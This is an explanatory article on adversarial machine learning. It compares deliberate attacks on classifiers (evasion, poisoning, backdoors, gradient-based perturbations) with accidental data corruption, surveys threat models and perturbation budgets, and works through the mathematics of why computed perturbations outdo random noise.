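# Adversarial attacks as intentional data corruption: the assumed opponent and how it differs from statistical models of bad data

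## What does it mean to call an attack on a neural network data corruption?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the data that the network learns from or works on, intended to make its output wrong. In the best-known attacks, someone changes thousands of pixel values in an image by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that recognised the original image misclassifies the altered one. Researchers have also built attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and face-recognition systems. The field that studies these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

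Data can also be corrupted by accident. Cameras blur images, tired labellers press the wrong key, and programs that collect pictures from the web pick up mislabelled ones. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1960s under the heading of robust statistics. In both attacks and accidents, the model receives different data from what it should have received. Two papers from the Ruhr University Bochum, *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning* (Lederer, 2020) and *DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021), start from this similarity and treat attacks as one kind of data corruption, caused by an opponent. How well that description fits depends on which data the opponent corrupts and when, and judging this requires knowing how a network makes a prediction.

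### From photographs to a prediction

The builders of a road-sign classifier first collect photographs of signs and have people label each one "stop", "speed limit" and so on. They then preprocess the photographs by cropping them, shrinking them to, say, 32 by 32 pixels, and scaling every colour value to lie between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of attacks, describes pictures of this size in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 images in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so each picture is now a list x of 3,072 numbers, with a label y.

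The network is a function f with a large set of adjustable numbers w, its weights. In a simple network each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result, and every layer except the last then sets negative values to zero. The last layer produces one score per class, which a further formula turns into probabilities. Training means choosing w so that these probabilities agree with the labels. The usual yardstick for one picture is the cross-entropy loss ℓ, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the label is indeed "stop", the loss is about 0.1; if it gives "stop" only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training on a data set D of n pictures looks for the weights that minimise the sum

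L(D, w) = ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ),

and it does so in small steps, each time moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A car's camera takes a new photograph, the same preprocessing shrinks it, and the network returns a class. The whole chain, from data collection and preprocessing through training to the output, is the pipeline.

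Bad data can get in at almost any stage. During collection, a labeller may mistake one sign for another, or a stranger may upload wrongly labelled pictures to a public collection that the builders later download. During preprocessing, a bug may crop out half the sign, or someone with access to the storage may swap files. The training step doesn't check the data and fits whatever it receives. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" gives a good network a loss of 4.6 or more, so minimising the loss pulls the weights towards the mistake, and more strongly than it would for a picture the network already gets right. At prediction time, the sign may have mud on it, or a sticker whose pattern someone worked out on a computer.

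Data corruption is any change, whatever its cause, that makes the data a model receives differ from the data its builders meant it to receive. This definition needs a point of comparison. For a road sign, the obvious one is the sign as the road authority put it up. A malicious PDF has no clean original, because the attacker writes the entire file. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) therefore measures changes from the attacker's "desired instance", in effect the file the attacker would send if there were no detector. This works as a definition, but it only loosely fits the everyday sense of corruption as good data gone bad.

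### Altering the input, or altering what the network learns

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters at test time, after training has finished, so that the trained network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, speak of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Security researchers call the same manoeuvre evasion. With the road signs, the opponent takes a picture x of a stop sign and searches for a nearby picture x′ on which the network does as badly as possible:

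maximise ℓ(f(x′; w), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the distance between two pictures, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to a single input. The weights w are constants because the opponent changes only the picture. The network stays the same, so the next driver's clean photograph gets the usual answer.

In poisoning, the opponent corrupts the training data in order to change what the model learns. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, write this as two problems, one inside the other:

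maximise L(D_val, w\*) over D_c, where w\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_c, w) over w.

D_tr is the clean part of the training data, D_c contains the samples that the opponent slips in, and D_val is a separate set of untouched pictures on which the opponent measures the damage. The part after "where" is ordinary training. The weights are no longer constants, because they depend on the poison, so an opponent who wants the best poison has to work out how each candidate would change them. This takes much more computation than evasion because, as Biggio and Roli point out, a gradient-based attack has to retrain the classifier repeatedly while it adjusts the samples. The poisoned network can later misclassify clean pictures.

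A backdoor is a behaviour that the opponent plants by poisoning the training data and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Biggio and Roli illustrate it with a stop sign that carries a trigger and is labelled as a speed-limit sign in the training data. Such samples lie far from the rest of the training data in the network's feature space, so the network can learn to classify inputs in that region as speed-limit signs while still handling ordinary stop signs correctly. A test on ordinary pictures would then not reveal the backdoor. The opponent needs access during training to plant the behaviour and again later, perhaps after months, to show the trigger to the camera. A backdoor still belongs with training-time corruption, because a network trained on clean pictures would generally not have learned to associate the trigger with a speed limit.

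The literature uses the word "adversarial" loosely enough to cause confusion. In their abstract, Biggio and Roli apply "adversarial examples" to data altered either during training or at test time, and elsewhere they mention "adversarial training examples" as a recent name for poisoned training data. But "adversarial training" usually means a defence in which the network's builders generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly.

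### The "mean-spirited opponent"

Lederer's paper is about statistical guarantees for training on flawed data. Lederer writes that adversarial attacks mean that parts of the data "are corrupted by a 'mean-spirited opponent.'" The paper then turns to problems that Lederer considers "arguably more common". Much data collection is automatic, and the size of the data sets makes their quality hard to maintain. Many data sets are convenience samples, used because they were at hand, whether or not they suited the purpose.

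Huang and Lederer adopt the phrase and define it more precisely. They describe adversarial attacks as "intentional corruptions of the data with the goal of exploiting weaknesses" in specific deep-learning pipelines. The corruption must therefore be intentional and aimed at the weaknesses of a particular pipeline. Mud on a sign meets neither condition. A vandal's spray paint suggests that corruption can meet the first condition without the second, since the vandal intends the damage but probably isn't trying to exploit a pipeline's weaknesses.

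Huang and Lederer contrast the opponent with what they call a much more general notion of "good" and "bad" samples. They divide the data into informative and problematic samples, "irrespective of what the source of the corruption is", and add that nobody knows in practice which are which, since otherwise one could simply discard the problematic ones. Their training method, DeepMoM, tries to limit the influence of the bad samples without identifying them. They have in mind corruption from measurement errors, unreliable sources and convenience sampling, which they imitate in their experiments by adding random noise or randomly swapping labels.

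Neither paper separates corruption at test time from corruption at training time. Lederer assumes that the n training pairs and the new pair used to measure the network's error all come independently from one distribution. In a worked example, each number in an input comes from a corrupting distribution with probability c and from a normal distribution otherwise. Lederer names measurement errors as a source of such flaws, but also universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different images. Under this model, a new image is as likely to contain flaws as the training images were, the flaws are of the same kind, and nobody chooses them to suit the trained network. In Huang and Lederer's paper, the good and bad samples are primarily training samples.

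The attack papers that the two cite are mostly about attacks on networks that have finished training. Both refer to the survey by Yuan and colleagues, in whose threat model (the statement of what the opponent wants, knows and may do) adversaries "can attack only at the testing/deploying stage" and cannot change the model or its training data. Yuan and colleagues mention poisoning as an interesting topic but leave it out for lack of space. The other works on the two lists include attacks on face recognition, a security laboratory's research on Tesla's Autopilot, and an attack that changes a single pixel, all directed at trained networks. So when Huang and Lederer contrast the opponent with the bad sample, they are to a fair extent contrasting corrupt test inputs with corrupt training samples, and some of the apparent difference in intent may be a difference in timing.

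What a defence can do depends a good deal on when the data is corrupted. A training method that tolerates bad samples relies, roughly speaking, on the good ones outweighing them. When the network is given a single corrupted photograph of a stop sign, there are no good samples to outweigh it. Clean training data doesn't prevent such attacks either. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained their networks in the ordinary way on unpoisoned data and still found an adversarial example for every picture they tried.

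The limits on the opponent are also measured in different units. At test time the usual limit is ε, which caps how far any one input may move, though the opponent may well be allowed to move all of them. For poisoning the usual limit is the contamination fraction η, the share of samples that may be corrupt, and the opponent can make each of those as wrong as they like. There is no general way to convert one limit into the other, so we can infer little about one from a proof or an experiment about the other alone. The standard taxonomies separate the two for similar reasons. In its guidance *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025 edition), NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion and poisoning as separate types of attack.

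### From spam filters to image networks

Researchers were studying this opponent before the attacks on deep networks that made the subject famous. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could get past filters that add up a weight for each word in an email; Lowd and Meek followed a year later. Spammers needed only a few changes that left the message readable, such as misspelling words typical of spam or adding words typical of legitimate mail. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues were sorting attacks by whether they reach the training data or only the test data. Attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's output or loss changes fastest, came a little later. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio and co-workers with the first gradient-based attacks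 of both kinds. Their 2012 attack poisoned the training data of support vector machines, a family of classifiers that predates deep learning, and their 2013 attack altered test data to evade support vector machines and small neural networks. In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to see what the networks had learned rather than to attack them. They expected that changing the predicted class would take a visible change to the object or its background, but found that alterations the eye could hardly detect were enough. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to produce adversarial examples.

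### Does the intent matter?

The word "intentional" in Huang and Lederer's definition has no corresponding term in the formulas above. If mud and a sticker left exactly the same pixel values, the network's output would be the same. Intent can enter the mathematics only by letting someone choose the corruption after looking at the network or the training data. Biggio and colleagues make the related point that an adversary who adapts to the classifier breaks stationarity, the classical assumption that data keep arriving from one unchanging distribution. This raises the question of whether a guarantee for bad data still holds when the bad data depend on what the guarantee is about, and if so, how much weaker it becomes.

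Lederer's claim that ordinary flaws are more common than attacks sounds right, but it rests on general observations about how people gather data, not on counts of either. Someone deciding how to protect a road-sign classifier would want to know whether opponents with the necessary skill and access appear in practice, and whether a defence against them would also help with mud on the signs.

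## What is the opponent assumed to want, know and be able to do?

An engineer who says that a road-sign classifier resists attack has to specify which attacks, because an opponent who can rewrite the network's weights or paint over the whole sign will always win. The threat model states which opponents the claim covers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the opponent's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Huang and Lederer's definition gives the opponent a goal, to exploit the weaknesses of a particular pipeline, but doesn't specify what the opponent knows or how much data they may change.

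### Goals

The least demanding opponent only wants the network to be less sure of "stop". Others want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "speed limit" (a targeted attack). *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) also describes an opponent who starts with no sign and composes a pattern of speckles that the network puts in a chosen class. The formula for adversarial examples describes an untargeted opponent. A targeted one picks a wrong class t and minimises the loss on t instead. Targeted attacks are generally harder, since with ten classes only one of the nine wrong answers will do. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for an attack that singles out particular samples or users, whichever wrong class results.

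Security researchers also ask what kind of damage the opponent wants to cause. Ling Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) distinguish violations of integrity, availability and privacy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. A spam message that gets past a filter violates integrity, but the filter otherwise keeps working. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The group built one against SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from email. The attacker sends messages containing a large part of the dictionary, and the filter trains on them as spam. It then starts to catch legitimate mail that uses the same words. A user who keeps losing real messages will probably switch the filter off.

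An opponent who violates privacy wants information about the training data or the model. "Data corruption" describes this attack poorly, because the opponent can often get the information by querying the model and studying its answers, without corrupting any data.

### Knowledge

Biggio and Roli divide the opponent's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the model's features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box opponent knows all four. A grey-box opponent knows some of them, typically the features and the type of model, and has to collect similar data and train a substitute model to practise attacks on.

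A black-box opponent can only send inputs and observe the outputs, so how much they learn depends heavily on what the system returns. If it returns scores, the opponent can change one pixel, see the probability of "stop" fall from 0.97 to 0.96, keep the change and try another pixel. If it returns only labels, the output is "stop" both before and after the change, and the opponent learns very little. Papernot and colleagues also consider a weaker opponent, who can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs.

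Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all about the target, though some papers describe such attackers. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals and takes pixels as input. An attacker without such knowledge may waste effort. For instance, adding code that never runs to a malicious program has no effect on a detector that monitors what programs do while they run.

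### Capabilities

NIST lists six capabilities. An opponent may control some of the training data, the test data, the model's parameters or the source code, and may be able to query the model. The remaining item, "label limit", is a restriction under which the opponent can alter training samples but can't choose their labels. Only control over training or test data allows data corruption in the strict sense. An opponent who edits the parameters or the training code can leave every sample untouched, and a training method that tolerates bad samples doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite that method.

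Ling Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit on how much data the opponent may change. An insertion model limits the share of corrupt samples, as η does, and an alteration model limits the size of the changes, as ε does. The alteration model can apply to training as well as testing. The group used it for a poisoning attack on a detector that learns what normal traffic on a computer network looks like. Each of the detector's data points records the traffic on every link during one time slot. Since other people are using the network too, the attacker can add traffic but can't control the whole record.

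That detector retrains every week, so how often the opponent can act also matters. In one version of the attack, the opponent adds a little extra traffic in the first week and then increases the amount by 1 to 15 per cent a week. Each week's detector has learned from slightly polluted data, so it tolerates slightly more added traffic. Slower increases take many weeks but are harder to notice.

Other limits come from the application. A spammer writes the whole message but cannot control the information that mail relays add on the way. Changes may also cost money or spoil what the opponent is trying to deliver. Research papers often simplify these limits by treating a capability or a piece of knowledge as either present or absent, according to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023).

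### The perturbation budget

For images, the usual limit is a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. Write δ = x′ − x for the change to a picture, with one entry δᵢ for each of its d colour values. The two commonest budgets are

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, with the maximum over all i,

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ ε.

A budget ε can be interpreted only with its norm and the scale of the data. An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately and lets the opponent change all of them, while an L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which the opponent can spread out or concentrate. The small road-sign pictures have 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.03, allows every value to move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and moving them all by that much gives an L2 norm of about 1.7. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows the opponent to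 move a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each.

Computing a norm is a quick substitute for having people check millions of altered pictures by hand to confirm that the sign still shows what it showed before. Carlini and colleagues state the underlying assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the true class. If so, the original label y is still right, and any other answer from the network is an error. Papers often treat this condition as the same as the stronger one that a person would not notice the change. Black stickers on a stop sign can be obvious, for example, without changing its true class.

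The assumption that every change within the budget preserves the true label can fail even for ordinary photographs. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a change safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it doesn't. They start from a picture of a rose hip and apply random noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation, each with an L∞ norm of 240/255, almost the full range. The picture still shows a rose hip after each of these changes. A fourth change with the same norm turns it into a picture of something else. An L∞ budget large enough to allow the three safe changes therefore also allows the unsafe one, and a network that answered "rose hip" for all four would count as robust under that budget even though it misclassified the fourth picture.

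Their remedy is to replace the norm with a more general threat function d(x, δ), which assigns a degree of threat to the change δ at the particular picture x. The threat model then allows every δ with d(x, δ) ≤ ε. A norm is the special case that ignores x and usually ignores direction too. The function they propose, Projected Displacement, looks at where the change is heading:

d(x, δ) = max over u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

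Each u is a unit vector pointing from x towards a training picture of another class. The product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ goes in that direction, and g(x, u) is, by default, half the distance to that picture. A change that covers half the distance to such a picture therefore scores at least 1. A change that points towards none of them scores close to 0, even if it is large.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied each of 150 common corruptions (30 types at five strengths) to 5,000 pictures and compared the average threats with those of unsafe changes. No L∞ threshold that excluded the unsafe changes could admit all the harmless ones, because some blurs and noises were as large as a change of class. Projected Displacement separated most of the harmless changes from the unsafe ones. The test was fairly easy, though, because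 each unsafe change replaced one whole photograph with another. Repainting a 30 as an 80 on a speed-limit sign changes the true label while altering far less of the image, and the experiment doesn't show how Projected Displacement would rate that.

In other settings, it makes no sense to require that a change go unnoticed. Some malware contacts its operators through machine-generated web addresses. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) doesn't require attacks on detectors of these addresses to be inconspicuous, because ordinary users never see the requests. An altered malware file must still do its harmful work, but any number of its bytes can change.

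### Why the opponent gets to know everything

Analysts usually assume the opponent knows everything about the system, although few real opponents would. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle (1883) holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, because designs leak and one leak can end any security that depends on keeping them secret. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box evaluation, which assumes this full knowledge, could also spread because researchers published the code of their defences and models.

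The defender may still keep a secret that works like a key. Carlini and colleagues ask that it be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each prediction can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

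A guarantee against an opponent who knows everything about the network also covers opponents who know less, provided that they keep to the same budget. A typical robustness theorem states that f(x + δ) gives the right class for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. This holds however the opponent finds δ. An experiment shows only that the attacks someone tried have failed. Neither covers an opponent who exceeds the budget. The usual threat model is therefore lopsided, because the opponent knows every weight in the network but may not change any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

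Ling Huang and colleagues warn that assuming the attacker has an unrealistic amount of information may make a model too pessimistic. In their own work, they generally assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm, but they varied how much the attacker knew about the data, which defenders can often protect separately.

### How mean-spirited?

In the formula for adversarial examples, the opponent's only goal is to maximise the defender's loss. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The defender's best reply is to choose the weights that minimise the worst-case loss.

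In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) give the email provider and the spammers separate cost functions, because a fraudster's profit is not simply the reverse of the provider's success rate. The provider's cost depends on how much mail it misclassifies, with heavier weights for mistakes that matter more. The senders' cost rises when the filter's decisions go against their interests and when they change their messages, because a disguised advertisement sells less. If both sides move at once, Brückner and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the senders can study the filter first, a Stackelberg game fits better, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds.

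Assuming self-interest lets the provider avoid defending against attacks that nobody would profit from, but the provider must then know what the senders want and what they lose by making changes. Brückner and colleagues also need the equilibrium to be unique, because if the two sides play according to different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. They corrected an earlier theorem of their own on this point. The zero-sum assumption doesn't require knowing the senders' motives. Preparing for its worst case also covers a self-interested opponent with the same available moves, but the resulting filter may be worse than necessary.

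*Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) moves further from the idea of an attacker. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and another called Contestant then alters the inputs, at a cost, to get a favourable decision. Contestant could be a loan applicant who opens an extra account because the bank's formula rewards it. For general costs, even approximating Jury's best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. For one natural class of costs, Jury can get as close to the best result as desired. That result relies on a key assumption about how costs depend on the features, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls strong and somewhat unrealistic. The 2020 paper also extends the game to people who want different outcomes.

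Defences against such an opponent can hurt people who have done little wrong. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that an institution that makes its classifier more robust to gaming also widens the gap between how much disadvantaged and advantaged groups must do to be accepted.

In the mathematics, the attacker is whoever alters the data and the defender is whoever's model suffers, regardless of which is in the right. Sometimes the attacker has the better claim to sympathy. In January 2024 Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. It alters a picture slightly, so that a person still sees, for example, a cow in a field, while a model in training picks up features of a leather handbag. If enough such pictures enter the training data, the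 generator starts to draw handbags when users ask for cows. Technically this is poisoning, with the artist as the opponent and a limit on the changes to keep the picture looking right. The makers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until companies are better off paying for licences. An artist might be content if the company left the pictures out, and then neither side would need to lose much.

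The opponent does not have to be a real person. An engineer who expects no attacks could still want to imagine an opponent, because a search for the worst case may find a failure that random testing would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that failure.

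### From Barreno to NIST

Most of these distinctions go back to Barreno and colleagues. Ling Huang and colleagues restated the scheme in 2011 and added privacy to it. Besides separating attacks on training data from attacks on test data, their version classifies attacks by security violation and by specificity, meaning whether the attack targets a few particular cases or a broad class of them. Biggio and Roli later added the question of which wrong class the opponent wants. In *SoK* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues extended the analysis from the learning algorithm to the whole pipeline, including the sensors that collect the data and whatever acts on the output.

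NIST's current taxonomy, published in March 2025, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning, and the opponent's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Specificity is no longer a separate axis, but it appears in the names of attacks such as "targeted poisoning". For generative systems, which produce text or images, NIST adds the goal of misuse, in which the opponent wants the model to do something its developers tried to prevent. Vassilev's slides on the 2025 edition list AI agents and supply-chain attacks among the updates. In December 2026, NIST's website still presented the edition as final, with notes on minor corrections.

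### A threat model for a cheque reader

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, attacked commercial software that reads cheques for mobile deposits. The software converts the photograph to pure black and white, and then one model reads the amount in digits while another reads it in words. If the two disagree, or if either is unsure, the system flags the cheque. The threat model for someone who holds a cheque for 100 and wants 900 looks like this:

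| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity, targeted: both models read the same wrong amount, with high confidence |
| Knowledge | Black box with scores: the probabilities of the few likeliest amounts |
| Data within reach | The black-and-white image of one cheque; no training data |
| Budget | At most k flipped pixels, all on the edges of pen strokes |
| Cost | Each query takes time and may cost money |

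Balkanski and colleagues count flipped pixels (the L0 norm) instead of using the usual budgets, because each pixel in the cheque images is either 0 (black) or 1 (white). An L∞ budget below 1 would forbid every change, and a budget of 1 would permit every image. A few flipped pixels can still be obvious, such as black dots on white paper, so the researchers allowed flips only where black meets white. Their attack then needed more flips, but the result was harder to see. It succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques. One difficulty was that each of the two models reports only a few likely amounts, and the true amount may be the only one on both lists.

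Now suppose that the opponent can't edit the image and has to write on the paper. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2019) notes that noise printed over a signature can only add ink. On the cheque, the opponent can therefore turn white pixels black but not black pixels white, which allows them to thicken a stroke but not thin it. This may remove about half the possible moves, and we can infer little about this opponent from the figure of 19 in 111. A guarantee against k arbitrary flips may not cover this attack, even though it is weaker, because the cheque now passes through a camera, and a shadow or a slight tilt can flip more than k pixels before anyone adds ink.

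Changing the opponent's goal would matter even more. An opponent who only wants to delay a rival's payments needs to make just one of the two models misread the amount, because the system will then flag the cheque automatically.

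## Why does a computed corruption do more harm than random noise of the same size?

Take a picture of a stop sign and move each of its 3,072 colour values up or down by 8/255. If a coin toss decides each direction, an ordinary network will usually still answer "stop". If an opponent who knows the weights decides, the network will almost always get it wrong. Both altered pictures are equally far from the original, whether one measures with the L∞ or the L2 norm. The opponent has only picked better directions, by solving, at least roughly, the untargeted attacker's problem with an L∞ budget:

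maximise ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

### Following the gradient

Trying out the combinations is hopeless, since 3,072 values that can each go up or down give 2³⁰⁷² candidates. The opponent uses the gradient of the loss instead. This is a list of slopes g₁, …, g_d, one per colour value, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the i-th value increases. Training already computes slopes of this kind for the weights, by a procedure called backpropagation, and the same procedure gives them for the picture. For a small change δ,

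ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

Each term contains only one entry of δ, so the opponent can choose the entries separately. The best choice for δᵢ is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(g).

This raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Goodfellow and colleagues published this as the fast gradient sign method, and it takes about as much computation as finding the gradient for one picture in training. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, a single step made a network misclassify 87 per cent of the test pictures, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6 per cent. A targeted opponent instead takes the step that lowers the loss on the chosen class. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Adversarial attack on deep learning* show this for a picture of a cat that the opponent wants classified as an iguana.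 With an L2 budget, the best step is δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which changes the input more where the slopes are steeper.

The slopes are only accurate close to x. A network's loss is curved, so a direction that looks good at the start may be a poor one by the time the change reaches 8/255. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking several smaller steps of size α and computing the slopes afresh each time:

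δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g at x + δ)).

The clip is the projection step. It cuts any entry beyond ±ε back to the limit. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attack pictures during training with ten steps of 2/255, which are typical settings for a budget of 8/255.

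Climbing the loss in this way may end on a minor peak and miss a much higher one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

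All of this requires the model's weights. If the weights are hidden but the model returns scores, the opponent can estimate each slope by raising one colour value by a small amount h and dividing the change in the score by h. For a small picture, this takes 3,073 queries per gradient, and more than 30,000 for ten steps. Trial and error can take fewer queries, and so can an attack computed on a substitute model, if it also works on the target.

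### A linear classifier by hand

A classifier simple enough to work out on paper shows where the advantage comes from. It computes a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b

and answers "stop" if the score is positive. Suppose that d = 3,072, that every weight is either +1 or −1, and that our picture has a score of 20. The slopes of the score are simply the weights, and they are the same everywhere, so the gradient sign step is exact. To push the score down, the opponent subtracts 8/255 from every value with weight +1 and adds 8/255 to every value with weight −1. Each of these changes lowers the score by about 0.031, and together they lower it by

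3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4.

The score falls from 20 to about −76.

Now let coin tosses pick the signs. Each value still moves the score by 0.031, but up as often as down, and most of the movements cancel. The average effect is zero. The variances of independent changes add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

The opponent's change is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as effective as a typical random one. Random noise would push the score from 20 to zero only if the coin tosses came out 11.5 standard deviations from the average, which happens less than once in 10²⁸ attempts.

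The opponent can bring the score to zero without using the whole budget, by changing each value by 20/3,072, or about 1.7/255. Image files store values in whole steps of 1/255, so two steps per value are more than enough. Random signs would need a change of about 92/255 per value before the standard deviation of their effect on the score reached 20, and noise of that size is easily visible.

The opponent can shift a linear model's score by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single value moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. They tested the attack on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent with an ε of 0.25. That is a large change, but people can still read the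 digits.

The factor of 55 depends on the weights being equal in size. In general, the opponent changes the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), while random signs change it with a standard deviation of ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²). If k weights are equal in size and the rest are zero, the ratio of these two quantities is √k. With a single non-zero weight, the ratio is 1. Both methods then change the score by the same amount, but random signs move it in the opponent's intended direction only half the time.

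That exception applies only to the L∞ budget. Under an L2 budget, the same opponent can put the whole change into the one value that matters, while random noise puts nearly all of its change into the other 3,071. The ratio is then √d again. It is √d for any weights, because the opponent moves the score by ε‖w‖₂, while a change of the same length in a random direction moves it by an amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√d.

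### How much choice does the opponent need?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved theorems comparing computed corruption with random noise. They measure how large a change must be, in the L2 norm, before the predicted class changes. The length of the shortest such change is the distance from the picture to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches. For a linear classifier, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long, where d is the number of input dimensions.

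They also consider cases in between. Draw m directions at random and let the opponent combine them in any way, but use no others. The shortest change that works now has a length of about

√(d/m) · r.

The ideal direction points straight at the boundary, and its projection onto a random m-dimensional subspace keeps about √(m/d) of its length. An opponent restricted to that subspace therefore needs a corruption about √(d/m) times as large as r, the smallest that reaches the boundary. With m = d the required size is r, and with m = 0.01d it is about 10r. For the small road-sign pictures, m = 0.01d means about 31 random patterns out of 3,072, and an opponent restricted to those is still more than five times as efficient as pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues describe such corruption as overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial. This suggests that an opponent with little control over the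 data can still do much more harm than mud or a bad camera.

The theorem holds with high probability, but its constants are close to 1 only when m, the number of random directions, is a few hundred or more. For a single random direction and two classes, typical values in the formulas place the required length only between about 0.3 and 33 times √d · r, with a probability of at least 70 per cent. A wide range is partly unavoidable, because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away. The √d for pure noise is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

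Neural networks aren't linear, and if the boundary curves around the picture, much smaller random noise could cross it. Fawzi and colleagues' result for nonlinear classifiers therefore requires the boundary between the predicted class and each nearby class to be smooth and nearly flat. They measure flatness by finding the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, then using the smallest such ball over all points. Its radius must be at least 5d/m times the distance from the picture to that boundary, and more when m is small. That is at least 500 times the distance for m = d/100, and more than 15,000 times for a single random direction in a picture with 3,072 values. If both conditions hold, the factor √(d/m) still applies, with somewhat looser constants.

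Fawzi and colleagues tested four image networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits). For 1,000 pictures per network, they computed the shortest change that fooled the network, first in the whole space and then in random subspaces of decreasing size, down to m = d/100. On average, the measured lengths were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, a very good fit for a theory with no adjustable parameters. They measured no smaller subspaces, and for a single random direction they show only one example, a cauliflower that the network labels "artichoke" once the noise is clearly visible. They also did not measure the curvature that the theorem is about, which is hard to do in so many dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, and these looked nearly flat except where boundaries with different classes meet.

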